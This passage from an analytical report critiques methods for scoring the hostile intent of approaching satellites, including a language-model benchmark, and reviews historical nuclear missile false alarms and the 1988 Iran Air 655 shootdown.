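and otherwise the payoff is zero. Red may do best by behaving the same way before the order as after it, so that no change gives it away. It can also stage false approaches to use up Blue's alert time.

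He and colleagues set out the rules of the game and leave the analysis of the best strategies to later work, so there is no result yet on which policy Blue should choose or how many false alerts it would cause. The game also leaves out the main concern about escalation, because Blue's alerts cannot influence whether or when the order to attack comes. A false alert only uses up some of Blue's alert time. A defender who used such a game to set an alert policy would be ignoring the risk that an alert could provoke an attack.

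### Measuring the time to a strike

He and colleagues propose three alert policies. Under the simplest, Blue goes on alert whenever Red is within a set distance, but Red can easily exploit this by waiting just outside that distance. Blue could instead go on alert when Red's current path leads to a collision in the near future, but Red might change course only at the last moment. Under the most demanding policy, Blue calculates how quickly Red could reach it with a single burn at any time in the coming day, and goes on alert if that time becomes too short.

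The program finds that time by solving Lambert's problem, which means finding the orbit that connects two positions in a given flight time. It tries many combinations of departure time and flight time, calculates the delta-v each would need, and discards those that need more than 500 m/s. The shortest remaining flight time is the minimum time to intercept.

The program makes this calculation twice when a new element set for Red arrives. It first uses the old set, as if Red had not maneuvered, to get a time T_pre. It then uses the new set to get T_post. The intent score is

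T_pre ÷ (T_pre + T_post)

A score of 0.5 means that nothing has changed. A score close to 1 means that Red can now strike much sooner than it could have on its old path, and a score close to 0 means the opposite.

The 500 m/s limit is an assumption, because outsiders rarely know how much fuel a satellite has left. It is more than four times the 117 m/s needed to match orbital planes in the approach to ICEYE-X36, and many small satellites could not achieve it. At 500 m/s, a spacecraft gains 30 km on its target every minute, so the program treats almost any nearby satellite as a fast interceptor.

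### A cargo ship that scored 0.96

He and colleagues tested the score on HTV-1, a Japanese cargo ship that flew to the International Space Station in September 2009. On September 17, after the ship had made two burns and reached a point 5 km behind the station, a new element set reduced the minimum time to intercept from 22 minutes to 1 minute. The score was 22/23, or 0.96.

The paper counts this as a success and states that the method correctly classified all of the ship's known maneuvers. But it also says that scores near 1 indicate "a high likelihood of hostile maneuvers." By that definition, the score of 0.96 was a false alarm, because HTV-1 was delivering supplies and the station's crew was expecting it.

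The program correctly detected, from public data alone, that the ship had gained the ability to hit the station within a minute. But the score measures opportunity, so "intent" is the wrong name for it. An operator could also keep a list of expected visitors and ignore their scores. This would solve the problem for cargo ships but not for inspection satellites, which arrive without permission and also gain the ability to strike.

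The score also has some weaknesses as a measure of opportunity. After the ship's first burn, the time fell from 5 minutes to 3, giving a score of 0.63. A day later it fell from 2 minutes to 1, giving a score of 0.67, although the ship had made no publicly documented maneuver in between. He and his colleagues read 0.67 as showing no significant hostile intent, but it is higher than the score for a real burn. When they varied the assumed delta-v limit from 100 to 1,000 m/s, the score of 0.96 stayed above 0.9, but the score of 0.67 dropped to 0.5 once the limit passed 800 m/s.

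The warning also came late. HTV-1 reached the point 5 km behind the station at 1:59 p.m. Universal Time, but the program didn't produce its high score until 6:08 p.m., when the next usable element set arrived. The station's robotic arm caught the ship at 7:51 p.m. An attacker at that distance could have struck during the four hours before the warning.

An attacker could keep the score low by approaching gradually, because the score depends only on the ratio of the two times. Suppose Red cuts its time to intercept from 22 minutes to 1 in nine steps, dividing it by about 1.4 each time, and a new element set appears after each step. Each step scores only 0.59. Once Red has parked next to Blue, its time to intercept stops changing and the score returns to 0.5. A Luch satellite that sat beside a communications satellite for five months would score about 0.5 for most of its stay. The minimum time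 to intercept is a better warning, because it would remain short throughout the stay.

### Kosmos 2542 and SJ-25

The paper's second case is the Russian pair Kosmos 2542 and 2543 near the American spy satellite USA-245. The score rose from 0.67 on January 20, 2020, to 0.91 on January 22, while the distance stayed at about 370 km and no one had documented a maneuver. The rise may be a sign of a deliberate maneuver too small to show up in the distance data, as He and colleagues suggest, but errors in the element sets could also have changed the calculated times. The paper includes no scores for satellites known to be coasting, which would have shown how often that happens.

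The third case is the approach of China's SJ-25 to SJ-21 in June 2025. The paper gives the highest score as 0.78 in a table, 0.80 in the text and 0.91 in a caption. Any of these values would indicate a growing threat, but both satellites belonged to China and were apparently practicing refueling.

None of the three cases is a known attack, and no independent source labeled any of the maneuvers hostile, so the paper's evidence of success is that high scores coincided with approaches. The paper reports no false-alarm rate. Running the same program on several hundred ordinary pairs of satellites and counting the high scores would give an estimate.

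### The Hostile Intent Probability Engine

*Hostile Intent Probability Engine* (Christopherson, Kardas and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with a much simpler starting point, distance. The program is a project by students at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, working with the company Millennial Software. It is not an operational system, although US Space Command hosts the May 2026 report on its website.

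The team considered surrounding the protected satellite with nested cubes, each representing a different level of hostility, but rejected them because a cube's corners are farther from its center than its faces are. It chose a single sphere with an adjustable radius and classified any satellite inside it as hostile. The students valued the yes-or-no result because operators would find it easy to understand. This is the policy that He and colleagues describe as easily tricked. It would also flag as hostile every servicing craft that approached and every neighboring satellite that drifted within range.

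For satellites that come close enough, the program then estimates the chances of a collision, jamming, grappling and an attack with directed energy, such as a laser. It checks whether the other satellite has the necessary equipment and, for jamming, whether it works in the right frequency band. It forecasts the closest approach, generates many random versions of it to reflect errors in the orbits, and counts how many fall within the weapon's range. It then combines the four results into a hostility score, using adjustable weights. The program can also consider history, such as repeated close approaches.

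These are estimates of what a satellite could do. A satellite with a jammer that passes well within jamming range would get a probability near 100%, whatever its operator intended. The estimate for grappling can be far too low, because the program starts with an error of 1 km in each direction for each satellite. With errors that large, even two satellites whose predicted positions coincide exactly have about one chance in ten million of being within 10 meters of each other. A satellite about to seize its target could therefore get a grappling probability near zero.

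The program also assumes that neither satellite maneuvers during the period it analyzes. That is reasonable for debris, but a satellite sent to grab or ram another will usually have to fire its engine at the end of its approach.

The team set a target of at least 80% for judging intent and reports that the program met it. The test data came from a generator, and the students defined which cases counted as hostile. The report does not give the number of harmless cases or false alarms, and it describes the same target as both "precision" and "accuracy." Precision is the share of flagged cases that were hostile. Accuracy is the share of all cases judged correctly, so a program that called every case hostile would reach 80% if four out of five cases were hostile. The students acknowledge that the design needs further testing with real data.

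### Neural networks and Bayesian networks

Other researchers train programs to recognize intent from examples. A neural network by Li, Yang and Luo, as described by He and colleagues, turns the path of one satellite relative to another into an image-like pattern and assigns it to one of eleven categories of malicious intent. If all the categories are malicious, the program can distinguish between threats but cannot identify a harmless approach, so another program would have to rule out harmless approaches first. Shen and colleagues trained their network on paths generated by a pursuit game instead of records of past behavior. Its accuracy against real hostile maneuvers is unknown, according to He and colleagues.

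Boumeftah and Kurt did include 1,200 benign cases in the simulated encounters described in the previous section. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to separate benign, covert and threatening satellites. It was right 68.7% of the time using motion alone, 67.6% using radio measurements alone, and 94.7% using both, compared with 33% for guessing.

The improvement is large, but the radio measurements include data throughput, which falls during jamming, so much of the added accuracy may come from detecting an attack in progress. That would help an operator find out why a link has failed, but it would be much less useful for predicting whether a silent satellite will start jamming next week. The 68.7% accuracy from motion alone is more relevant to that prediction, though it depends on how the researchers programmed each class of simulated satellite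 to move.

The combined program found 96% of the covert cases, and 89% of the cases it labeled covert were covert. The paper also reports the errors for each class, including benign satellites. The 89% figure would be much lower if only one satellite in a thousand were a threat.

A dynamic Bayesian network keeps a probability for each possible intent and updates it as new observations arrive. Its assumptions are more visible because its designers must specify how likely each movement is under each intent and how likely an intent is to change from one day to the next. *Spacecraft Guardian Strategy Design via Motion-Intent Recognition in Orbital Games* (2025) cites a network of this kind by Chen, Li and colleagues that predicts whether a satellite intends to approach another.

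The assumed rate at which a satellite's intent changes can dominate the result. Suppose a satellite parks beside another for 150 days and would behave the same way whether or not it had orders to attack. If the designers assume a 1% chance each day that such an order arrives, the calculated probability that the satellite is hostile climbs from zero to 78% by the end, even though its behavior gives no evidence of hostility. If they assume 0.01% a day, the probability reaches only 1.5%. No public record could show which assumption is better.

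Some designs extend this approach beyond a single pair of satellites. Charles River Analytics' *A Probabilistic Approach to Improve Offensive and Defensive Space Control* describes plans for PICASSA, a tool for DARPA's Hallmark program. PICASSA would estimate probabilities for several linked questions, such as which valuable satellite is the target, whether the attacker will use a close approach, and who is responsible. It would also help planners set thresholds for sending a warning to more senior people. The company's description includes no test results.

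### Language models

All of these programs work mainly from movements, signals and lists of equipment. A language model can also use written information, such as an announcement that Japan had launched a cargo ship to the space station. That announcement would have explained HTV-1's approach immediately, but a program that used only orbital data could not take it into account.

AstroMind, the set of 133 scenarios built by Liu and colleagues, tests whether models can combine noisy tracking data with invented announcements, technical assessments, news reports and rumors, some of which contradict each other. Of its 399 questions, 66 are about the purpose of a maneuver, 92 are about the level of threat, and 241 are about physical quantities, such as the size of a burn.

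The Chinese model Qwen3 scored highest on intent, at 67.7%, and a related model called QwQ scored highest on threat, at 66.7%. Qwen3 answered only 49% of the threat questions correctly, so a model that can name a maneuver may still misjudge its danger. Qwen3 did much better on physical questions, with a median error of less than 0.5% on the 111 for which the scoring program could extract a usable number.

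The ranking on intent is unreliable because the test is small. Liu and colleagues exclude questions a model failed to answer from its score. Qwen3's 67.7% is consistent with 42 correct answers out of 62, and the 64.6% for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, is consistent with 42 out of 65. Qwen3 may therefore lead only because it left three more questions unanswered. With 62 answers, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points in either direction.

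Liu and colleagues tested only small open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, because satellites have little computing power and rules on sensitive data can prevent the use of cloud services. An analysis center on the ground could run much larger models. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in this test, so its scores do not establish the limit of what language models can do. Better reasoning would probably help a model reconcile conflicting reports, but it would not reveal an order that had left no trace in the evidence.

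The researchers also tried a prompt that made models list the known facts, plan a calculation, check the units and review the result. Its effect varied by model, raising Llama-3's accuracy on threat from 18% to 28% but slightly lowering that of a small version of Qwen3. The researchers didn't compare the models with humans, so nobody knows whether a trained analyst would score above or below 67%.

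The hostile labels come from how the researchers designed each scenario. About 70% of the scenarios belong to categories of ordinary operations, such as docking, deploying equipment or turning to face the Earth, so the test has a better supply of harmless cases than most. But it includes almost no station-keeping burns, which a working program would have to process constantly. The published results also give only overall accuracy, which counts rating a harmless satellite as a high threat the same as rating an attacker as a low one, so readers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate.

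### How many harmless cases a test needs

If a program raises no alarm in n independent harmless cases, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. The 500 burn-free runs by Han and colleagues narrow the rate for maneuver detection to between about 2% and 5%. No test of intent scoring described above provides a comparable estimate from real satellites.

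Public archives hold plenty of suitable data. Geostationary satellites often share a small region of the belt for years, and spacecraft have been docking with space stations for decades. Developers could run their programs on old element sets in the order they arrived and publish every alarm. The cases would not be fully independent, since a hundred cargo flights that follow the same procedure provide less information than a hundred different approaches.

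A low false-alarm rate for cargo ships and neighbors would also be weak evidence of a low rate for foreign inspection satellites, whose approaches are the most likely to cause a crisis. Only about 50 such approaches are publicly known. Even if all were harmless and a program flagged none, its true false-alarm rate for such approaches could still be as high as 6%.

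## False alarms in missile warning

Much more evidence exists about mistakes in missile warning than about satellite approaches, because missile-warning crews have handled thousands of ambiguous events and governments have released some of the records. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack on the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia has so far been false. For five of these alarms, the records are good enough to trace the fault, the response and the discovery of the error.

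### A moonrise in 1960

On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, sent NORAD reports of a massive Soviet attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9%. The radar was picking up its own signals, reflected from the rising moon. Wright explains in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) that nobody had considered this possibility when designing the system. The 99.9% figure therefore meant little, because it did not account for reflections from the moon.

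Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that NORAD went to its highest alert level, and Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* reports that NORAD called Greenland to have someone check the radar. Accounts differ on whether the response was calm or panicked. It is unclear how long the doubt lasted, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, indicates that staff quickly recognized the error. Scientists fixed the problem within weeks. A radar echo takes about 2.6 seconds to return from the moon and 0.03 seconds from a missile 4,500 km away, so software can easily tell them apart once its designers know it needs to.

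### Test data on live displays in 1979

Test software caused the alarm of November 9, 1979, when a simulated mass attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays. The displays showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, and the National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400. Newspapers blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

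Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that a White House military aide, William Odom, forwarded as *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed something was wrong. The warning satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no missiles. Brown wrote that officers determined in less than six minutes that the alarm was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

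Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews also went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. The memo is the more direct record, though Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter.

Brown also wrote that new rules had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records two more such errors four months later, on consecutive days. On March 5 a computer treated a simulated target as real, and on March 6 an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly and transmitted test data as real. Generals were monitoring both tests, staff recognized the errors at once, and no forces reacted. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer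 for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. The military eventually spent $16 million on a separate test center, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

### A faulty chip in 1980

NORAD tested its lines to other command centers by constantly sending a message formatted as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some zeros with 2s. On May 28, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and one at a backup command center in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began investigating.

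The fault returned on June 3. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night from declassified records. At 2:25 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first warning, SAC ordered its bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected a launch, SAC's display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and a few minutes later the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. Soon afterward a display listed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

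By this time officers at every command post believed the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a conference of senior commanders at 2:49. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate inquiry (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also set off routine steps for surviving an attack, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC ended its alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first warning.

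On June 6, the fault recurred while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the backup center's showed 2,020. NORAD had installed a program to catch the error, but it did not do so immediately, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). SAC crews started their engines again. NORAD rejected the warning within about four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

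On both days, officers recognized the error because the sensors showed no missiles, the command centers' displays disagreed, and the numbers followed no plausible pattern. NORAD staff could not see the false messages they were sending, because their own display received its data by another route. The explanation that a faulty chip inserted stray 2s does not account for displays of 6 or 9,000 missiles, and NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in later tests.

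Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reportedly heard by telephone that 2,200 missiles were coming, and learned that the alarm was false a minute before he planned to call the president. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on June 3, 1980. The later date is more likely because the faulty chip was then filling displays with 2s, which fits the reported 2,200 missiles.

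### Sunlight on clouds in 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow where officers checked such reports. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that a satellite, Cosmos 1382, had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds over a missile base in Montana. Soviet engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb such light. Near the equinox, however, the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

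Petrov judged that nobody would start a war with just five missiles, and reported that the alarm was false. He also distrusted the satellites, which had entered service in late 1982 before they were fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* notes. Soviet satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars at most 15, so Petrov had to judge the alarm before the radars could confirm or refute it.

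### A research rocket in 1995

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off the coast of Norway. Its altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine, but American and Norwegian scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the radar crew did not know about it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022).

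The duty general passed the alert to his superiors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* suggests that he may have feared a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse could disable Russian equipment. Within minutes, officers worked out that the rocket was heading toward the Arctic island of Spitsbergen and posed no threat. The alert reportedly did not reach missile launch crews.

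President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear briefcase," the portable link to his commanders, for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) presents conflicting accounts. In one, Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. Russia has never officially disclosed the details, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*.

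### How many warnings there were

Hart and Goldwater published the official counts for 1979 and the first half of 1980.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display Conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack Conference | 0 | 0 |

A Missile Display Conference connected duty officers at the four main command posts so that they could evaluate sensor data. The 3,703 routine conferences dealt with launches that threatened nobody, natural heat sources that looked like rockets, and planned changes to the sensors. Counting them all as false alarms of nuclear war would greatly exaggerate the number of such alarms. The 147 conferences about possible threats are closer to what most people mean by an alarm, though some concerned real launches.

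A Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started measures to protect American forces. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president.

Computer or communications faults led to two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences, in November 1979 and on June 3, 1980. The other two concerned real objects. On October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon detected a spent rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false report of a missile launch. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes." On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's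 possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

GAO lists June 6, 1980, as a fifth such conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, places the incident below that level. The counts also leave out most equipment faults. NORAD estimated that equipment sent false information two or three times a year, but it kept no records of these errors before June 1980. The public learned of the six-second May 28 alarm only decades later. In 1985 GAO found that false events "have not stopped."

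### When a second sensor helps

The American warning system paired infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, with radars, which later detect the missile itself. This use of two kinds of sensor to confirm a launch is called dual phenomenology. Sunlight can look like engine heat to a satellite, and the moon can return a radar signal, but neither is likely to produce readings on both sensors that fit a single missile flight.

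The method worked in 1979 and 1980 partly because some of the sensor data bypassed NORAD's faulty equipment. The satellites and the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts. Other radars, including those that would track land-based missiles coming over the Arctic, reported only to NORAD. When SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, its officers could not check those radars directly and had to rely on the satellites and on NORAD.

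In 1960, the United States did not yet have warning satellites to check the Thule radar against. In 1983, the Soviet Union had both satellites and radars, but the curve of the Earth hid missiles from its radars early in their flight. In 1984, it apparently began keeping a backup satellite in geostationary orbit so that at least one satellite would have a view free of reflections. The backup provided a second angle much sooner than a radar could, although both satellites still detected infrared light.

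A second sensor would have helped little in 1995, because it would only have confirmed that the rocket was real. The same was true of the Soviet training launches in March 1980 and is true of most satellite approaches.

### What software could have checked

Many of the checks that exposed these errors were simple enough to automate, but some depended on knowledge that no sensor could supply.

| Alarm | Check that software could perform | Check that relied on people or context |
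|---|---|---|
| 1960, moonrise | Reject echoes with the moon's long delay, once designers knew of the problem | Ask staff in Greenland to inspect the radar |
| 1979, test data | Compare the display with satellites and radars | Doubt an attack at a time of low tension |
| 1980, chip | Compare the message sent with the sensor data, and displays with one another | Notice that the attack made no sense |
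| 1983, sunlight | Compare views from two satellites, and later radar data | Doubt that a war would start with five missiles |
| 1995, research rocket | Calculate the path and match it to announced launches | Judge whether one missile could begin an attack |

After June 1980, NORAD added software that traced each message through the system to make sure it matched the original data. It also changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting crews.

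Petrov's judgment would be harder to program. A rule that fewer than ten missiles cannot be an attack would have given the right answer in 1983, but an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it. A small attack seemed implausible to Petrov, but in 1995 some Russian officers feared that a single missile could blind their radars before the main attack.

Political context is an equally unreliable guide. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that low tension in 1979 encouraged skepticism from the start. During a crisis, the same reasoning would have made an alarm from the same fault more believable. Petrov's decision is remarkable partly because Soviet leaders then feared that an upcoming NATO exercise might conceal an invasion.

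Routine information can resolve some doubts more easily. David Finkleman, a former chief technical officer of NORAD, points out in SpaceNews that governments normally announce rocket launches to pilots and sailors, and that intelligence agencies look for preparations for unannounced ones. Finkleman argues that recognizing unusual satellite operations requires similar groundwork, including contact with the satellites' operators. Norway had given notice of its 1995 rocket launch, but Russian officials failed to pass it to the radar crew.

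### Redundancy or luck

Officials at the time saw the American incidents as evidence that the safeguards worked. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system corrected errors before they could spread dangerously. In June 1980, he wrote in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had correctly evaluated the machines' errors and that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. They considered it prudent to have started the bombers' engines, because senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before an attack.

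The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed in the 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he treated the incidents as "normal accidents," failures to be expected in complex systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways. He argued that a false alarm might have gone further if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also argued that by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, officials avoided examining the system's design and learned less than they should have.

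Several details support Sagan's concern about design. NORAD's constant test message was a safeguard, but it allowed a broken chip to produce attack warnings. The conference that was meant to end the June 3 incident caused a command aircraft to take off. The remedies announced after the November alarm did not prevent the March errors, and the program installed after June 3 did not prevent the June 6 alert. Even Brown privately told Carter that the 1980 incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computer system.

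These failures do not show that war was close, because other barriers remained in each case. The United States never convened a Missile Attack Conference. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union and later Russia planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their territory before launching missiles, so neither the 1983 nor the 1995 alarm would have led directly to a launch. He rates the danger of the 1995 incident at 3 out of 10, but Chatham House says that the 1983 alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation.

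The two sides differ mainly on whether the remaining barriers would have failed independently. Officials who rely on the same display and share the belief that war is imminent could all accept the same false alarm. The peacetime record shows that sensor checks usually catch equipment faults, but it provides much less evidence about how people would judge an alarm in a crisis.

The records also show people following procedures after they had stopped believing the data. Podvig sees no good explanation for why officers did not end the June 3 incident sooner, and concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little. Hart and Goldwater had the opposite worry, that crews might dismiss a real attack as another fault if it began with stray and erroneous data. Training officers to expect such an attack could make them more reluctant to dismiss a false alarm.

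False alarms can also worry the other side. After the November 1979 incident, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger." American officials sent a reply that a State Department adviser considered gratuitously insulting. When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, a defense official could offer only the hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

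### What survival proves

The record of false alarms has a survivorship problem. If one had caused a full-scale nuclear war, this history would have been hard to write, so people who study the record will tend to find that every alarm ended safely, even if the risk was high.

Suppose there have been 20 serious false alarms. If each had a 1% chance of causing a war, the chance of avoiding war every time was 82%. If each had a 10% chance, it was 12%. The absence of war would normally be evidence for the lower risk, by about seven to one. But if a war would have left no one to study the record, every researcher would see 20 safe outcomes at either risk, and some philosophers would say that the record is evidence for neither.

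That conclusion is too strong if many people would survive a nuclear war. Suppose a war would leave one-tenth as many researchers as there are now. A randomly chosen researcher would then have a 98% chance of seeing a history without nuclear war at the lower risk and a 58% chance at the higher one. Such a history would still favor the lower risk, but by only 1.7 to one. Others reject this approach and argue that the absence of war should count as ordinary evidence.

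Researchers can reduce survivorship bias by examining how far each alarm progressed, because people survive to study alarms that stop partway. None of the 147 conferences about possible threats led to a Missile Attack Conference. If the cases were independent and alike, this suggests an escalation rate below about 2% at 95% confidence. For the four Threat Assessment Conferences alone, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 53%. These estimates are less certain because governments may have hidden their worst incidents and left many trivial ones unrecorded. RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a method it consistently used to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

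### Machine learning and time to check

Computers have classified possible missile launches for decades. In 1980 the American system compared each infrared source with the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles, and the designers of the Soviet satellites took pride in leaving the assessment to computers. Machine learning can replace such fixed comparisons with patterns found in large data sets. Finkleman agrees that AI can help distinguish a launch from background noise but argues that it cannot do the intelligence work needed to know where and when to look.

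Learned filters should work best on false signals that the sensors have recorded many times. By 2000, according to Forden and colleagues, Russia had more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena that could help its engineers design better systems. A country with a newer system has less data to learn from. Wright noted in 2015 that China did not yet have a missile-warning system and predicted that it would discover its own surprises when it built one. Even a large archive would not have included a radar signal from the rising moon before the Thule radar first detected one.

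Software that combines all sensor readings into one score could also hide the disagreements that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. Podvig imagines the faulty display of 1980 as an assessment from a sophisticated AI program. SAC could still have called NORAD, but NORAD's staff might not have been able to tell whether the warning was false if they did not know how the program reached its conclusion. A promise to keep AI out of launch decisions would not solve this, because leaders would still rely on what the software showed them. A safer display would show each sensor's reading beside the combined score and mark any sensor that should have detected the missiles but had not.

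The time saved by faster software depends on what the crew is waiting for. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Wright estimates that a president would have perhaps 10 minutes to decide. If software classified a launch in one minute instead of five, officials would gain four minutes in which to check it. But radar could not confirm the launch any sooner, because the missile would still have to rise above the radar's horizon. With the Soviet sensors of 1983, the radars could confirm an attack about 15 minutes after the satellites reported it, so faster classification would have lengthened the wait with an unconfirmed alarm from about 10 minutes to 14. The extra time would be useful for checking other satellites and telephoning other command posts, but dangerous if procedures required forces to start preparing as soon as the software raised an alarm.

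## Airliners and friendly aircraft misidentified by air defenses

Missile-warning crews caught their false alarms in time, but air-defense crews misidentified and shot down two airliners and two friendly military aircraft in 1988, 2003 and 2020, killing 469 people. Official inquiries later compared what the equipment had recorded with what the crews believed.

### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

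The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) uses data tapes from the USS Vincennes to reconstruct the minutes before the ship shot down the airliner. The Airbus took off at 10:17 a.m. local time, and an operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. At about 10:20 another operator reported an F-14 fighter. A minute later the crew told headquarters that they would fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turned away, and the admiral in command agreed, provided that they warned it first. Captain Rogers held fire at 37 km because his crew had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He fired at 10:24, and the missiles struck it 15 km from the ship.

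The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the Airbus accurately throughout.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Mode III, which civil aircraft use | Mode II, which only military aircraft use |
| Altitude just before firing | About 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 380 knots | 445 knots |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. When an operator selected an aircraft, the equipment monitored the aircraft's location at that moment for replies, and kept monitoring the same place after the aircraft moved. The operator left the Airbus selected for almost 90 seconds as it flew away from Bandar Abbas. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply could have come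 from a military aircraft on the ground there.

The man who kept reporting that the aircraft was descending had a console that showed a steady climb, and investigators could not trace the reported descent to any instrument. He may have read out the distance, which was falling, instead of the altitude. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The officer in charge of air defense passed the reports to the captain without checking his own console, and the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude.

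The crew also took the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility, although an innocent pilot was quite likely to be silent too. Some of the ship's repeated warnings went out on a military frequency, and investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy with takeoff to monitor the civilian distress channel.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft harmless without needing to settle whether it was an F-14. He considered how close it would come to his ship, how little an F-14 could do to a ship, the absence of radar signals, and what earlier flights had done. Two of his crew worked out that it was a civilian pilgrimage flight. They say they told an officer, but the officer does not recall hearing it. On Vincennes, one officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (a commercial flight), and Captain Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

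General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the mistaken report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and Captain Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the default label did more harm than the false identification. But Rogers had already held fire once because evidence was missing, which suggests that an accurate report of a climb might have made him wait again.

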